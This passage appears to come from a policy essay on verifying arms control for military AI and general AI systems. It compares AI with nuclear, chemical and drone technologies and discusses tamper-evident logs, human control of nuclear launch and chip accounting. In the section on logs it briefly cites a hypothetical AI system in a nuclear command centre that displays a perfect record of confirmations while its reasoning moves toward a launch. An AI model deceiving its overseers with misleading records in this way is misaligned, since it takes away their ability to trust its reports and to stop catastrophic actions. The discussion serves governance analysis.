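Most comparisons concentrate on nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, describes a division between people who find the nuclear analogy helpful for understanding competition in AI and people who think it distracts from what is new. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that use the analogy and defends it, arguing that nuclear history can provide concepts, warnings and bold ideas even where the technologies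 differ. One of these works concludes from the failure of the Baruch Plan that rivals will reject any scheme that locks in one country's lead. Another notes how quickly Soviet spies learned American bomb designs, and warns AI developers not to postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.

Hatz's method favours her conclusion. She included only works that made recommendations for AI, so she would have left out a study that searched nuclear history and found nothing to recommend. Even so, most of the works in her review that discuss an "IAEA for AI" stress that software is harder to monitor than uranium, that private firms control much of the technology, and that governments lack the shared view of the danger that they had after Hiroshima.

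### Six technologies compared

The ratings in the table are rough judgements. Those for distinguishability and integration mostly follow Vaynman and Volpe.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | Scarce inputs | Holders | Speed of copying | Visible traces of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Low | Low in armies, high in industry | Few | A handful of suspected states; thousands of civilian plants | Months to years | Often after use; seldom from hidden stocks |
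| Nuclear material | Low | Low | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Nine armed states; others with civilian plants | Years to decades | Tests are obvious; secret production may not be |
| Long-range missiles | High since about 1970 | Low | Large engines, precise guidance | A small number of states | Years | Flight tests and launch sites |
| Armed drones | Low for small models | High | Few for small models | About 50 states with large models; many states and armed groups with small ones | Weeks to months | Wreckage, but not always the owner |
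| Autonomous weapons | Low between autonomous and remote-controlled modes | High | Few | At least 30 states with defensive guns; unknown for drones | Minutes, if the hardware exists | The attack, but rarely the mode |
| General-purpose AI agents | Low | High | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Private firms, and anyone with a downloaded model | Minutes to hours | Sometimes in computer records |

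Autonomous weapons raise a distinguishability problem that Vaynman and Volpe's measure does not cover. A Phalanx gun is clearly a weapon, but an observer at a distance cannot tell whether it is in automatic mode. Inspectors would have to tell a forbidden weapon from a permitted one, which may be harder than telling a weapon from a civilian product.

The most popular analogy for AI, nuclear material, is a poor match in two important respects, because it has the scarcest inputs in the table and is the slowest to copy. Armed drones are the closest match for autonomous weapons. For AI in general, Fujimoto and Benz draw a useful parallel with biological weapons, where private industry, the worldwide spread of research and the overlap with civilian work have obstructed verification. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

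### Three rules for one drone

A hypothetical drone has a camera, a small computer, a radio, a warhead and three modes. In manual mode, the operator steers it to the target. In follow mode, the operator marks a target and the drone pursues it. In search mode, the only one that makes it an autonomous weapon, the drone flies over an area and attacks whatever matches its list of targets.

Suppose a treaty forbids states to possess drones with search mode. Before an attack, a drone looks the same with or without it. Inspectors could read the software on a sample of drones, but they would also learn how it resists jamming, and the army could install search mode the day after they left. Outsiders might get better evidence after an attack. If enemy soldiers captured a drone with the search program in its memory, they could prove a breach even if the crew had not used search mode. Not finding the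 program would prove little, since the owner might have erased it.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest avoiding the software problem by banning all small armed drones, autonomous or not. Outsiders could see much more easily whether states were complying with such a ban. But it would take away a weapon that Ukraine and Russia use every day, so both would almost certainly refuse it.

A requirement that an operator approve each attack would be hard for outsiders to verify. Before an attack, they could read the army's manuals and perhaps count its trained operators, but there would be no approval yet to check. Afterwards, the damage would look the same with or without approval. A fibre-optic cable leading away from the wreck would show that an operator could have stayed in control. Heavy jamming would suggest that an operator could not have, but a drone in follow mode can also finish its attack without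 a radio link. The best evidence would be the army's own records, and even genuine records might show only that someone pressed a button after 20 seconds.

To verify a ban on autonomous attacks on people in towns, an inspector could check beforehand whether a drone's software contained a map of forbidden areas, though the army could delete the map later. After an attack, investigators could use satellite images, hospital records and witnesses to establish where it happened and whom it hit. They could not establish from this evidence whether the drone chose the victims, and the army could claim that an operator did. A treaty could instead treat every drone attack on people in a town as autonomous unless the drone's owner produced records of human approval. Armies would resist this because the records would reveal their tactics.

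The ban on attacks in towns also resembles the rules on submarines and bombing, which allowed the weapons in some circumstances and broke down in war. Soldiers often fight in towns, so commanders would soon want to use search mode there. The ban on possession is simpler, and a captured drone would provide better evidence of a violation, but governments that already rely on such drones have the most reason to reject it.

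### Objections to the comparison

Critics object that AI is not one technology, so no single treaty could govern it. Scharre and Lamberth propose regulating particular uses instead, as governments did with the products of the industrial revolution. But each narrow rule leaves a great deal unregulated. For example, a ban on autonomous weapons would not have applied to the American strike on the school in Minab. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses a broader definition based on purpose, but this would be hard to copy for AI because software has no quantity to check against its stated use.

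The speed of software updates is a more serious objection. Scharre and Lamberth accept that inspections will remain weak unless engineers can monitor software continuously or build limits into the hardware. With the invented values used earlier to illustrate Coe and Vaynman's model, no chance of detection is high enough once a state has more than about a 21 per cent chance per period of completing its new arms. An army that only has to install tested software would succeed almost every time.

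The same model suggests a partial reply. If a rival could change its own drones just as quickly, cheating would bring much less than the gain of 10 assumed in the example. A deal could survive even instant cheating if the gain were about 2. But the model assumes that everyone sees the new arms once they exist, and a rival might not notice new software until an attack, perhaps not even then.

Private ownership of AI is another objection. Fujimoto and Benz warn that companies may give too little weight to national interests. But private ownership has not prevented arms control before. The chemical industry, for example, accepted inspections after pressing for limits that protected its secrets. The objection is strongest for models that companies have already published, because a government cannot recall them, although it can still license new ones.

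Another weakness of historical comparison is that scholars choose their cases after they know the outcomes. Some of the works Hatz reviews include the caveats that nuclear weapons are a single case, that the historical record may be biased, and that nobody can rerun history without a treaty. Hatz replies that we can learn from failures too, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is among the most cited cases in her review. But lessons from failure have the same problem. The plan might have failed because it would have locked in the American lead, because Stalin wanted a bomb on any terms, or for both reasons, and one case isn't enough to tell which.

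Forecasts published in advance are a fairer test. Vaynman and Volpe published theirs in 2023, and by November 2026 no governments had agreed on a verified limit on military AI. This supports their forecast only weakly, because three years is a short time in arms control and a theory based on military value would have predicted the same result. An agreement with working inspections would be much stronger evidence against their forecast than the lack of one is for it.

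### Proposals for weapons

#### Tamper-evident logs

Fujimoto and Benz list logs among the parts of a military AI system that states might agree to share with inspectors. In a tamper-evident log, each entry contains a short code calculated from the entry before it, so the codes no longer match if anyone later changes an entry. An army could give the latest code to an outside body without revealing the log's contents, then release the entries only if a dispute arose.

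Nuclear inspectors' seals do a similar job, but they are useful only while inspectors can return to check them, which they can no longer do at most of Iran's facilities. Logs can show that nobody changed an entry, but not that the entry was true or complete. Fujimoto and Benz imagine an AI system in a nuclear command centre that displays a perfect record of confirmations while its reasoning leads towards a launch. A drone's log may also burn with the drone, so the army would need to record the chosen mode before launching it.

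#### Rules of conduct between forces

Scharre and Lamberth propose rules for how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels, and for how armed autonomous systems should signal before they use force. Other states could observe this behaviour without seeing any code. The agreement between the American and Soviet navies on incidents at sea is an encouraging precedent. But similar agreements with China have had poor results, which suggests that such rules work only if both sides want to avoid accidents.

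Autonomous ships might follow a rule on safe distances more consistently than captains do, though a software update could change their behaviour overnight. They would also make disputes harder to settle. Soviet and American officers could explain what a captain had been trying to do, but Fujimoto and Benz report the concern that nobody may be able to explain convincingly why an AI system acted as it did, or promise that it will not happen again. Reliable logs would help, and navies may be more willing to share them with each other privately than to give them to an international inspectorate.

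#### Human control of nuclear launch

The American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz argue for such control by citing Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American missiles. He judged it a false alarm, and investigators later found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. Petrov could not have ordered a nuclear strike himself, and nobody knows whether a different report from him would have led to war, but the case shows that a person with some doubts and a few minutes can correct a sensor's error.

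Scharre and Lamberth note that a rival probably could not observe AI's role in nuclear command. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union deployed Perimeter, a partly automatic system for launching a retaliatory strike, and the Western public learned of it only after the Cold War. The promise of human control may still guide each country's own officers and engineers. It is also likely to last, because it required so little of either government.

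### Proposals for general AI systems

The most detailed proposals for AI in general concern the chips that companies use to train large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets out six layers of verification and draws on methods from earlier arms treaties. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues want governments to be able to halt dangerous training runs. They propose a worldwide register of chips, records of each change of owner, checks on buyers, and hardware that stops working above a set limit. They accept that some of the hardware is not ready. One of them works for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI.

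Accounting for chips would resemble accounting for nuclear material, with the advantage that a few factories make nearly all advanced chips, while uranium comes from mines in many countries. A register could therefore record chips as they leave the factory. But inspectors would also have to trace the chips that companies have already sold. Hatz notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

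A calculation shows how accurate the accounts would have to be. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10²⁵ operations as a possible first ceiling for a training run. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days,

chips needed = 10²⁵ ÷ (990 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 3,200

These 3,200 chips are equivalent to the IAEA's "significant quantity". CNAS's estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 is more than 40 times as large, and even its lowest figure, 10,000, is about three times as large. The comparison is rough because not all the smuggled chips were H100s, and the strongest models now take far more than 10²⁵ operations to train. Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect better training methods to make any fixed ceiling outdated. If those methods halved the computing needed each year, 400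 chips would be enough after three years. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts revise the ceiling regularly, but lowering it would bring many more owners under the rules.

Nuclear safeguards caught North Korea's false declaration but missed Iraq's undeclared plants. Chip accounting would probably also work better on declared data centres than on hidden ones. Like export controls on chips, it would do almost nothing to limit drones. It also could not control a finished model once someone had copied it, a danger that Hatz notes has no direct nuclear parallel.

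Another proposal in Hatz's review would rely on threats instead of inspections. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", rivals would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any attempt at overwhelming superiority. The attacks on nuclear plants in Iraq and Iran are a closer precedent for this than mutual assured destruction, and they led to more secrecy or less monitoring. A state that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide its data centres, which would make any chip accounting system harder to run.
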